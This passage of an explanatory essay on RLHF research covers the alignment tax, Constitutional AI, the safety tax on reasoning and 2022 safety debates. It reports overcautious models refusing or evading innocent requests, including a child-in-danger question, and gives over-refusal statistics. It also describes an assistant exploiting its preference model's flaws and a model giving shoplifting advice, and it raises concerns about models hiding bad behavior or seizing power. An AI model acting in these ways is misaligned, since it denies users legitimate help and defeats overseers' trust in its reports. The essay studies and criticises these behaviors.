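Bai and colleagues also compared the HH models with helpful-only models, and found a positive alignment tax: crowdworkers who judged helpfulness alone preferred the helpful-only models. The researchers attributed this partly to how they had collected their data, but they expected some of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness to be real, and wrote that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin".

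The helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful behavior than the models also trained to be harmless, and Bai and colleagues warned that this would matter more as systems became more powerful. A company choosing between the two in 2022 had to give up some helpfulness to get the safer assistant.

### From a score to a win rate

The researchers expressed people's preferences as Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. The difference between two scores gives the chance that a crowdworker prefers model A's response to model B's:

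P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E(B) − E(A)) / 400))

where E(A) and E(B) are the two models' scores. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is 0.56, and 1 / 1.56 is 64 percent.

| Lead in Elo points | Chance of being preferred |
|---|---|
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

The Elo formula is the preference model formula from the first section in different units. One point of preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points (400 / ln 10 ≈ 173.7), and a lead of that size means a 73 percent chance of being preferred.

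Bai and colleagues plotted the helpfulness scores of their HH and helpful-only models on charts but did not give the size of the gap in the text. The table shows what a given gap would mean to a user. A model that trails by 50 points would still win 43 percent of the time. These win rates leave out cases in which a worker was not sure which response was better, because the researchers discarded them. Including those cases would make the models look more alike.

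The text does give win rates for a related comparison, and these instead favor the HH model. The researchers hired professional writers to write good assistant responses, then asked crowdworkers to rank these against responses from both models. Workers preferred the HH model's responses to the writers' 56 percent of the time, and the helpful-only model's 51 percent of the time. By the formula, the HH model scores 42 points above the writers and the helpful-only model 7 points above them. That 35-point difference implies that the HH model would win about 55 percent of direct comparisons with the helpful-only model.

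Bai and colleagues thought the order changed because the writers' prompts were unlike the workers' usual conversations. They considered many of them "softball questions", such as a request to explain fracking. Harmlessness training may well reduce helpfulness little or not at all on easy requests like these, because a cautious model has little reason to hold back on them. The comparison is only indirect, however, and the researchers trusted their usual rankings more.

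### The conflict inside the preference model

The same paper has a result about the preference model, which scores the responses that the assistant writes. The result sounds as if this cost disappears as models get larger, but it doesn't concern the assistant itself.

Bai and colleagues trained preference models on different mixtures of the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 percent, and kept the total at 42,000 comparisons. A preference model trained on only one kind scored well below the roughly 50 percent accuracy expected by chance on the other, which means it had learned something systematically wrong for that task. For example, if a user asks how to get into a neighbor's wifi network, a preference model trained only on helpfulness data will favor clear instructions over a refusal, even though the refusal is more harmless.

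With both kinds of data, a preference model can learn to apply one standard to ordinary requests and another to dangerous ones. To see how much the two goals still interfered, the researchers changed the weight of the harmlessness data in training:

L(total) = L(helpfulness) + λ · L(harmlessness)

Each L is a loss, a number that grows as the preference model gets worse at predicting people's choices. Training reduces the total. When λ is 1, the two losses count equally. When λ is 10, errors about harm count ten times as much as errors about helpfulness, so the preference model may learn too little about helpfulness.

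Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent in the one with 52 billion. These must be percentage points, because Bai and colleagues also describe the first change as a 7.4 percent rise in the error rate. They suggested that large preference models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. A model that separates them better can apply a strict standard to harmful requests with less effect on how it treats reasonable ones.

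The interference in the preference model shrank by about four fifths between the smallest model and the largest. This was a reason to expect that larger assistants would lose less helpfulness too, but it doesn't measure that loss. An accurate preference model can still produce an assistant that refuses too much if refusing is an easy way to get a high score, as happened with Anthropic's largest models.

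In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained preference models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. They describe the two aims as interfering with each other when a single model learns both.

### Why the models became too cautious

Earlier in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues wrote that this "greatly limited these models' utility".

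The researchers traced this to a difference in difficulty. Helping someone with an essay or a broken program takes skill, and the answer can nearly always be improved. To score well on a harmful request, a model only has to recognize it and reply with something like "I can't answer that." Reinforcement learning raises the easier score first. When the researchers compared the scores from training with those in their data, the 52-billion-parameter assistant's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range that people had judged, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise, so it would have been very hard to provoke into a harmful reply but not very useful.

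How the researchers collected the red-teaming data made this worse. A better response to a harmful request would explain what is wrong with it, and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. They called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". But their crowdworkers had always chosen the more harmful response, and the conversation had continued from there. After the first turn, the data therefore contained almost no examples of a good response changing the direction of a conversation, so the models learned what to avoid but very little about what to do instead.

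The workers had chosen the worse response so that they could fully explore the models' weaknesses, which was useful for other research at Anthropic. In early trials of the opposite instruction, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behavior while choosing the least harmful response. Bai and colleagues planned to collect data in which workers chose the best response, and advised others to do the same. In the meantime, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which they said partly solved the problem.

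Traces of it remained in the final HH model. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters. It answered a question about a violent husband directly and sympathetically, but when a user asked why their aunt tied them to a radiator, it said that it didn't understand the question. That response was harmless by the training's standard but would not help a child in danger. The researchers did not pick these as unusually bad examples. For each prompt, they showed the middle one of 17 responses ranked by their preference model.

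"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" also tests a way to block harmful requests without changing the assistant's training. The method records the activity inside a model as it reads ordinary requests for help, then measures how much the activity for a new request differs from that pattern. With no harmful examples, the best version ranked a harmful request as more unusual than an ordinary one in about 85 percent of random pairs. With ten harmful examples, this rose to 94 percent. Such a filter could be combined with a helpful-only model, but it would also reject some unusual but innocent requests, so it too would reduce helpfulness.

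### Constitutional AI

In December, Anthropic tried again to reduce the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgments of harm with those of a language model guided by a short list of written principles, called a constitution, but kept human judgments for helpfulness.

The process starts with a helpful-only model, which will answer nearly anything. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to point out what is harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer without the harm. In the new version, the model says that hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and could lead to legal trouble. The researchers fine-tune a base model on many such rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

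In the second stage, this fine-tuned model generates two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model chooses between them using one of 16 principles, such as picking the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. About 183,000 of these choices and about 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness train a preference model. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

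In the new experiment, the helpful-only model was again more helpful and more harmful than the HH model, which confirmed the earlier conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiment also suggested that the evasive answers arose because crowdworkers had rewarded them. The constitutional models were less harmful than the HH models at a given level of helpfulness, and they were "virtually never evasive". The change of method had reduced the conflict without any increase in model size.

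Some of the improvement may come from a change in how people judged the models. For this evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The HH model had been trained on judgments made without that instruction, so the new standard penalized evasiveness that its training had encouraged. Its harmlessness score even fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The new standard also made the helpful-only and HH models look much closer in harmlessness than they had in April. The researchers never trained an HH model on human harm judgments made under the new instruction, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the constitution and how much from no longer rewarding evasion.

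Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues scored the rewritten answers with preference models trained on human judgments. Each round of rewriting raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score. When the second stage went on too long, the models became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses to red teaming. The researchers described the loss of helpfulness as not large, but didn't claim that there was none.

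### Refusals of innocent requests

Researchers later split the drawbacks of harmlessness into refusals of innocent requests and lower scores on ability tests, both of which are easier to measure.

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench, two tests named in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), measure it with prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless in context, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program, which a model will refuse if it reacts to the word "kill".

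*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports results for small open models fine-tuned on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, came to resist more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, but their refusal rates on prompts that only seemed toxic rose above 20 percent. Early in training, the probability of refusing even a normal prompt reached about 10 percent. The study suggests that the training spreads refusals to any prompt the model represents similarly to a harmful one. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' idea that a model's success depends on how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

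### The safety tax on reasoning

The second part of the cost became a concern with reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from its level just before safety training. Like the comparison between the helpful-only and HH models, this definition uses an already capable, trained model as the baseline.

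Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the cost of harmlessness in three open reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, paired every question with the same kind of short reasoning and an immediate refusal, while the other, SafeChain, included long reasoning before the answer.

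The average accuracy of s1.1-32B on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 percent to 32.5 with DirectRefusal and to 56.3 with SafeChain. The loss with DirectRefusal was larger than the model's entire gain from reasoning training, since the ordinary model it came from scored 40.8. The researchers tested all three models on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The table gives the tax in points and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

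| Model | Safety data | GPQA tax | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 23.2 | 60.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 7.1 | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 15.2 | 50.7% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 1.0 | 50.7% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 14.6 | 29.5% | 1.2% |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 8.1 | 29.5% | 30.5% |

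Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety when a model is trained for one and then the other. DirectRefusal fits that description, with large gains in safety and large losses in reasoning. SafeChain fits it less well. With SafeChain, LIMO32B lost eight points on reasoning and became no safer. DeepSeek32B lost only one point but didn't become much safer either. Its loss was probably smaller because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so training on them changed its behavior less.

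The size of the DirectRefusal tax is probably due largely to the training data. Five passes through a thousand examples of brief, identical reasoning are likely to teach a model to reason briefly about everything, and the data included no ordinary questions. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, had trained on helpful and harmful requests together. DeepSeek also described the last stage of training its R1 model as improving helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning at the same time, but Huang and colleagues left that combination out of what they called a simplified process. Their results are good evidence that crude safety training can do serious damage, but much weaker evidence about how much capability a commercial model would lose.

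Their measure of harm is open to question too. Their example of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word, and many people would be happy for an assistant to answer it. If the test had many questions like that, some of the apparent improvement in safety was over-refusal.

Other researchers have found ways to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including shortening the reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites good results from merging models to reduce the losses from RLHF, but adds that a slight loss of performance remained with the methods it covers.

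Over-refusal has also been hard to eliminate. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares a new training method with two older ones, SafeChain and R2D, on six reasoning models. Models trained with SafeChain refused few innocent requests but had limited protection against harmful ones, while those trained with R2D were better protected but refused more innocent requests. The new method struck a better balance than either, but in some cases models trained with it still refused a significant number of innocent requests.

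## Whether the gain was in capability, usefulness or alignment

A model that scores better after RLHF may have learned new abilities, may use existing ones without careful prompting, or may give answers that suit the user better. The 2022 experiments didn't separate these gains, but most of their results look more like the last two than like new abilities. Later studies of reinforcement learning mostly support this, though researchers dispute what should count as new.

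### Three kinds of gain

When asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, InstructGPT explained it, but GPT-3 sometimes wrote a multiple-choice question instead. A hypothetical base model might explain such a list correctly 30 percent of the time when a user simply asks, and 90 percent of the time when the prompt begins with several well-answered questions about code. After RLHF, it would reach 90 percent without those examples.

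This model has no new ability, because the base model did just as well with the right prompt. The trained model would show a new ability only if it could explain programs that the base model gets wrong no matter how carefully people prompt it or how many tries they give it. Here, training made an existing ability easier to use, which helps a lot if the user can't write the right prompt and very little if they can.

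Giving an answer closer to what the user wants is a separate gain. Unlike the correctness of an explanation, which depends only on the program, fit depends on who is asking, since a teacher writing an exam might have wanted GPT-3's four options. InstructGPT's explanation wasn't quite correct, but it suited an ordinary user better than the four options did.

Doing what the user wants is also only one of the things people call alignment. *Position* (2026), a paper on the competing meanings of the word, argues that an intervention can promote alignment in one sense and work against it in another. When InstructGPT gave practical advice on shoplifting, it did what the user wanted but became worse for the shop.

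A higher test score without solved examples in the prompt can reflect a gain in capability, usefulness or alignment. Solved examples give the base model some of the help that training would otherwise provide in using abilities it already has, so a gain that remains when they are included is better evidence of a new ability. Anthropic's large models gained on average only without solved examples, and a prompt helped its code model slightly more than RLHF did. Both results look like easier access to existing abilities. InstructGPT's gains on HellaSwag and RTE remained with solved examples, so easier access may not explain all the gains.

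### Reward and distance from the starting model

Bai and colleagues wrote, "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability." They did not find it surprising that large models learn alignment more easily, just as they learn most skills more easily.

However, a model may be able to behave well but not do so. When told to look for harm in its own advice on hacking wifi, Anthropic's helpful-only model could point it out, so the later training changed its default behavior.

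Bai and colleagues were less sure what RLHF itself does. They asked whether it teaches new skills or focuses the model on "a sub-distribution of existing behaviors", meaning some of the answers that it could already give, and they called the question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". They suggested making it precise by measuring how far training moves a model from where it started. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

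D(π‖π₀) = average of log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π and π₀ mean the same as in the RLHF formula, and the average is over the trained model's own answers. If training has changed nothing, the divergence is zero.

Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of this divergence. To see why, suppose a model has only two possible answers, a good one that earns a reward of 1 and a bad one that earns 0, and starts by giving each half the time.

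| Chance of the good answer | Gain in reward | KL divergence | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.44 |

Doubling the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the divergence about four times as large, so its square root doubles too. The divergence grows like height near the bottom of a bowl, where going twice as far from the center takes you about four times as high. The reward rises by about the same amount with each early step, because nobody had optimized the starting model for reward and it was far from the maximum. The straight line therefore suggests that most of RLHF consists of fairly small changes to the model's probabilities.

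Bai and colleagues proposed that gains along the straight line might count as drawing on existing behaviors. They noticed that a similar relation holds when people select among a model's outputs without training it. Stiennon and colleagues had generated many summaries with one model and kept those that the preference model scored highest. This selection doesn't change the model, yet the reward rose with the divergence in much the same way.

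The comparison with choosing among a model's answers is weaker when the divergence is large. Keeping the best of N answers produces a divergence of about log N, so reaching a divergence of 20 by choosing alone would require generating about 485 million answers and keeping one. Bai and colleagues report that the divergence typically stayed below 100, so values like 20 were possible. It is a stretch to call an answer an existing behavior if the model would give it only once in hundreds of millions of tries.

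A straight line doesn't rule out new skills either, since a model could acquire one through many small changes. Also, the reward on the vertical axis is the preference model's score, which doesn't measure ability. When the researchers trained two preference models on separate halves of their data and used one for RLHF, their scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used for RLHF gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the assistant had begun to exploit that preference model's flaws.

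The relation helps explain how a small trained model could overtake a much larger base model. When Bai and colleagues scored models of different sizes with the same preference model, the lines were roughly parallel, so moving a model a given distance from its starting point raised its reward by about the same amount at every size. Small models started with lower rewards but could still exceed the rewards that large ones started with.

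### Usefulness and the abilities that matter for risk

Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF makes AI systems more useful without appearing to increase "the kind of capabilities that are directly relevant to risk". He also thought training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

A commenter objected that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. Christiano replied that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which used supervised training. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when people hadn't appreciated how good GPT-3 already was. He also thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

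If Christiano is right, ChatGPT mostly gave the public access to abilities that already existed. The InstructGPT experiment only partly supports him, because labelers preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the supervised one 73 percent of the time. That is more than a small improvement in how much people liked the answers, though this preference doesn't show that the model could do anything new.

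How reassuring this is depends on the risk. For misuse, easier access can be enough to do harm, as with InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting. Christiano was also concerned about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system turns against people too quickly for them to correct it. That danger depends more on what the system can do than on how easily users can get help from it.

### What the bonus is measured against

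Whether alignment training counts as a bonus or a tax can depend on the baseline. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, published in 2024, counts RLHF as a bonus because it makes the leading models less toxic and more useful, and because companies with little apparent interest in alignment have adopted it. A commenter replied that if human raters rewarded only helpfulness, and not harmlessness, the model's capabilities probably wouldn't suffer and might improve. On this view, helpfulness training produces the bonus, while harmlessness training may still be a tax, since users often complain about refusals.

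The essay answered by distinguishing methods that developers can direct at either alignment or capabilities from methods that inherently improve both. It described RLHF as probably the best example of the second kind. It also said it might be "a stretch" to count refusals as a lack of capability, because RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model.

The reply shows that a model with both improvements beats the base model, which the commenter hadn't denied. It doesn't show that the two improvements have to come together. Anthropic's helpful-only models are good evidence that they don't, because RLHF made those models more helpful but not harmless. RLHF therefore looks more like a method that developers can use to pursue either improvement.

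Each baseline used in 2022 answers a different question:

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with a bare request | Access, fit and any new ability together | Labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time |
| Base model with a good prompt | The same, with less of the access | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | What reinforcement learning adds | 73% |
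| Helpful-only model | The cost of harmlessness | Crowdworkers judging helpfulness preferred the helpful-only model |

Other commenters on the essay suggested comparisons that nobody had measured. One pointed out that alignment still has a cost if a company could have bought more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. Another wanted to compare how hard it is to build the first safe transformative AI with how hard it is to build the first dangerous one. Alignment research could make today's products better and still leave the safe system much harder to build than the dangerous one. The essay's authors agreed with this last point, which is close to Yudkowsky's original claim about extra time.

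In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (December 2022), Leike separates the performance tax from the development tax, which is the expense of alignment work, and the time-to-deployment tax, which is the delay before release.

Leike thought InstructGPT's performance tax was strongly negative in "usability" because base models "aren't trying to help you". Standard benchmarks don't capture usability well. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and Leike guessed that they still would if OpenAI used much more compute to generate the base models' answers. Leike added that this preference doesn't account for content restrictions, which could add a tax if the model refuses legitimate requests.

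The development tax was positive, but most of it didn't depend on model size, so it should shrink as a share of total cost as models become more expensive. The delay had also fallen, from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three for a "pretty good model", because OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Leike didn't expect the same methods to keep working. Once models do tasks that people struggle to judge, developers will need AI help to evaluate the answers. In 2022 they were still building the tools for this.

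Leike measures the performance tax in extra computing when the model answers, which is a natural way to measure easier access to an ability the model already has. The imaginary base model that explains a list correctly 30 percent of the time would need seven attempts for at least a 90 percent chance of one good explanation. The RLHF version is therefore equivalent to running the base model with about seven times the computing, provided someone can pick out the right answer. If the ability were new, no practical number of attempts by the base model would be enough.

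### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Since 2025 researchers have given models repeated attempts at the same problems to test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones. Most of this work covers training in which a program checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the solution to a math problem or running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, contrasts these verifiable rewards with the preference models of classic RLHF, which developers use when no program can check an answer. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so the research bears on the 2022 results only indirectly.

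The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it at least once is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on math, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

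Training can make a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first chance to 100 percent but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 10 to 50 percent. With 50 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

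Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, since a math checker tests only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest grade-school math problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that the base models could already reason their way to nearly everything the trained models solved. The exception was distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger one. Distillation raised the results at every number of attempts, as one would expect if it adds something new.

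In the closest test from 2022, Anthropic's RLHF code model instead stayed ahead of the original code model at every number of attempts up to a hundred. The original might have overtaken it with more attempts. It's also possible that RLHF on conversations with hardly any code left the range of programs the model wrote mostly intact, while training directly on math narrows the range of solutions.

### Small changes and the choice among strategies

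Other experiments have looked at which words training changes within an answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10 to 19.3 percent after reinforcement learning. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". When the researchers forced the base model to begin with the same word, and changed nothing else, its accuracy rose to 13.2 percent, recovering 35 percent of the gain. When they also let the trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4 percent of the time, they recovered 90.5 percent of the gain.

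Forcing the first word is much like careful prompting, so that part of the gain is clearly easier access to abilities the base model already had. The rest is harder to classify because the base model wrote 96 percent of the text but relied on the trained model at the points where the solution could succeed or fail.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a small model knew before reinforcement learning. They invented an arithmetic notation and two kinds of problem, finding the result of a series of steps and finding the starting number. They taught some models to work forward, some to work backward and some to do either, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on longer problems. The models that knew both strategies chose between them at random at first, but learned to match the strategy to the problem and got at least 95 percent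 right. Those that knew only one leveled off at about 50 or 60 percent. The researchers saw models get better at a strategy they already knew, but never saw one invent a new strategy.

A base model given a question is similar to the models that could use both strategies. It can answer the question or add more questions, as if continuing a worksheet, and RLHF trains it to answer.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) divided the gains of 20 published models into three parts: finishing within the length limit, answering correctly more reliably, and solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of math and physics problems. Yang compared the models with starting points that developers had already trained to reason at length, so the study offers little evidence about what that earlier training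 added. Yang also cites work reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve, and Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale training would do so.

### When a better skill becomes a new one

Part of the dispute is over the word "new". Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of solving the whole problem is

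0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

so the model would probably fail in all of 128 attempts. If training raises each step to 70 percent, the chance becomes

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

and the model succeeds about once in six attempts. Training has only improved steps that the model could already do, but to anyone watching the whole problem, it has made something impossible possible. Wang and colleagues call this a genuinely new capability. They tested the idea by training models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and giving them problems with two to five operations. The models' success on the longer problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the steps.

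The base model in this example would have about a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. A researcher who stops at 128 attempts will probably conclude that training created the ability, while one who continues to 1,024 will probably conclude that the base model already had it. Neither cutoff is obviously right, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the answer given astronomically many attempts. Whether or not training created the ability, the improvement is large for a user who gets one answer and can't check it.

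Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with expression structures they hadn't seen in training. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on separate math skills, but these did not reliably carry over to problems combining them, and accuracy was near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practice on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. Together these results suggest that reinforcement learning can extend what a model does by recombining skills,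 but only if the training problems require the combination or something close to it.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple reason why this kind of training struggles to go further. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and make the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, they all score zero, so the model has no better attempt to learn from. The researchers got around this by showing models worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the models' limits before each round of reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts at each problem, the resulting models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems than the base models did, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the figure by half a point. The worked solutions came from a teacher, much as in distillation.

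RLHF rarely gets stuck in this way, because a preference model gives different scores even to two bad answers. It can move a model toward the less bad answer, and then toward better ones, without any example of a good answer. In principle, RLHF can therefore take a model further from its starting point than training with a checker that only marks answers right or wrong. But the preference model is trained only on what people preferred, so on problems too hard for those people to judge, it may steer the model toward answers that merely look better.

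## What was said of the results in 2022

Safety researchers were arguing about RLHF before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. OpenAI welcomed its own results and hoped other companies would follow its example. Critics complained that the method improved capabilities, but their main fear was that it would teach AI systems to hide bad behavior. The argument that RLHF speeds up the field by making AI easier to sell is much easier to find in texts written after ChatGPT succeeded.

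The written evidence is thin. Apart from OpenAI's own statements, nearly all of it comes from LessWrong and two related sites, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users worry about AI catastrophes far more than most people do. Some of the main participants had worked together and also argued in private. Comments on these sites are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought of the results, let alone the public.

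### Before ChatGPT

People noticed early on that the InstructGPT result mattered for more than safety. In *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a writer on an MIT Media Lab alumni site predicted that the work would be "a big deal" and thought that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested". The writer's reason was that a much smaller model had performed equally well, though the result concerned labelers' preferences, not general performance. The post is undated but describes InstructGPT as recent, so it is probably from the first half of 2022.

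In March 2022, two months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Leike wrote about the danger of speeding up the field. Leike wanted to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system just good enough to take over alignment research from people. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critical essay from March 2023, quotes Leike's acknowledgment that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than it sped up alignment. Leike answered that AI systems would probably do AI research anyway once they were capable enough, in which case building one for alignment "wouldn't impact the overall rate of AI progress". The critic found this answer confusing. Leike was discussing a future research assistant, not InstructGPT, but people defend RLHF similarly, arguing that someone else would soon have developed it.

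In July Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published an essay arguing that an AI system trained mainly on human feedback would probably end up seizing power unless its developers took further precautions. A reader asked why safety researchers then worked on RLHF. The reader wrote that some critics thought it taught only brittle preferences, left room for deception and so brought more dangerous capabilities closer. The reader didn't name the critics, but the question shows that people were making this charge months before ChatGPT was released.

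Cotra gave three reasons for the earlier work on human feedback:

- The alternatives were worse. Developers could instead train an AI system on rewards that a computer calculates, such as points for winning games or proving theorems, and hope that it would somehow learn to follow instructions. Safety researchers wanted to move AI companies away from this.
- More ambitious safety methods depend on human feedback. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. Researchers could hardly test such methods until the basic version worked.
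- RLHF is a realistic baseline. A new method has to do better than human feedback alone to be worth using.

These were reasons for work that researchers had already done. Cotra thought safety researchers should now spend little additional time refining plain RLHF, for example by finding ways to train with fewer human judgments, and said the alignment researchers she had talked to largely agreed. She didn't directly answer the charge about capabilities. All three reasons describe benefits to safety, and could all be true even if RLHF also sped up AI.

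In another exchange that year, a commenter suggested leaving RLHF to the companies, which would train on human feedback anyway because they wanted their products to follow instructions. The commenter argued that safety researchers should spend their limited time on the problems RLHF would leave unsolved, but hadn't thought about this much and did not fully endorse it. A respondent agreed with it as a rule of thumb, but saw good news in the assumption that companies would use human feedback by default. Ten years earlier, people working on alignment had wondered how anyone could write human values into a reward by hand. The respondent thought safety researchers had since helped to speed up the adoption of a "safer-looking paradigm".

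On August 24, OpenAI welcomed the results in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), in which Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in training models to be aligned. As evidence, they noted that people preferred InstructGPT to a far larger model and that this training took few resources, including about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. They hoped the result would lead other companies to invest more in alignment and users to expect safer models. They also promised to share their alignment research openly when it was safe to do so, because they wanted every developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as people, to use the best methods available.

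The three researchers were frank about InstructGPT's faults, including an alignment tax that the public benchmarks had not shown. Some customers found its answers "significantly less creative" than the base models'.

OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI either, because a model might learn to tell people what they want to hear once they can no longer judge its work well. OpenAI planned to train other models to help the evaluators. One early model wrote critical comments on summaries, and people who read these comments found 50 percent more flaws. OpenAI therefore valued RLHF partly as a component of later methods, as did Cotra.

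The researchers listed several limitations of their approach. For example, a model capable enough to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use if it was not properly aligned. They did not list the possibility that RLHF would bring AGI closer, though Leike had discussed a similar danger in March.

A much harsher judgment of RLHF followed within days. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, had estimated on LessWrong that the company had about 100 people working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that the figure of 30 was probably too high, because all of the RLHF work was "basically capabilities work which makes alignment harder in the long term". He accused the people doing it of paying lip service to alignment while enjoying prestigious, well-paid jobs in machine learning.

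Wentworth's main objection was that RLHF can hide bad behavior, not that it would speed up AI. RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, so it also rewards any habit that happens to hide bad behavior from them, even in a model too weak to plan a deception. As obvious failures become rarer, people lose the warnings that might have made them stop in time.

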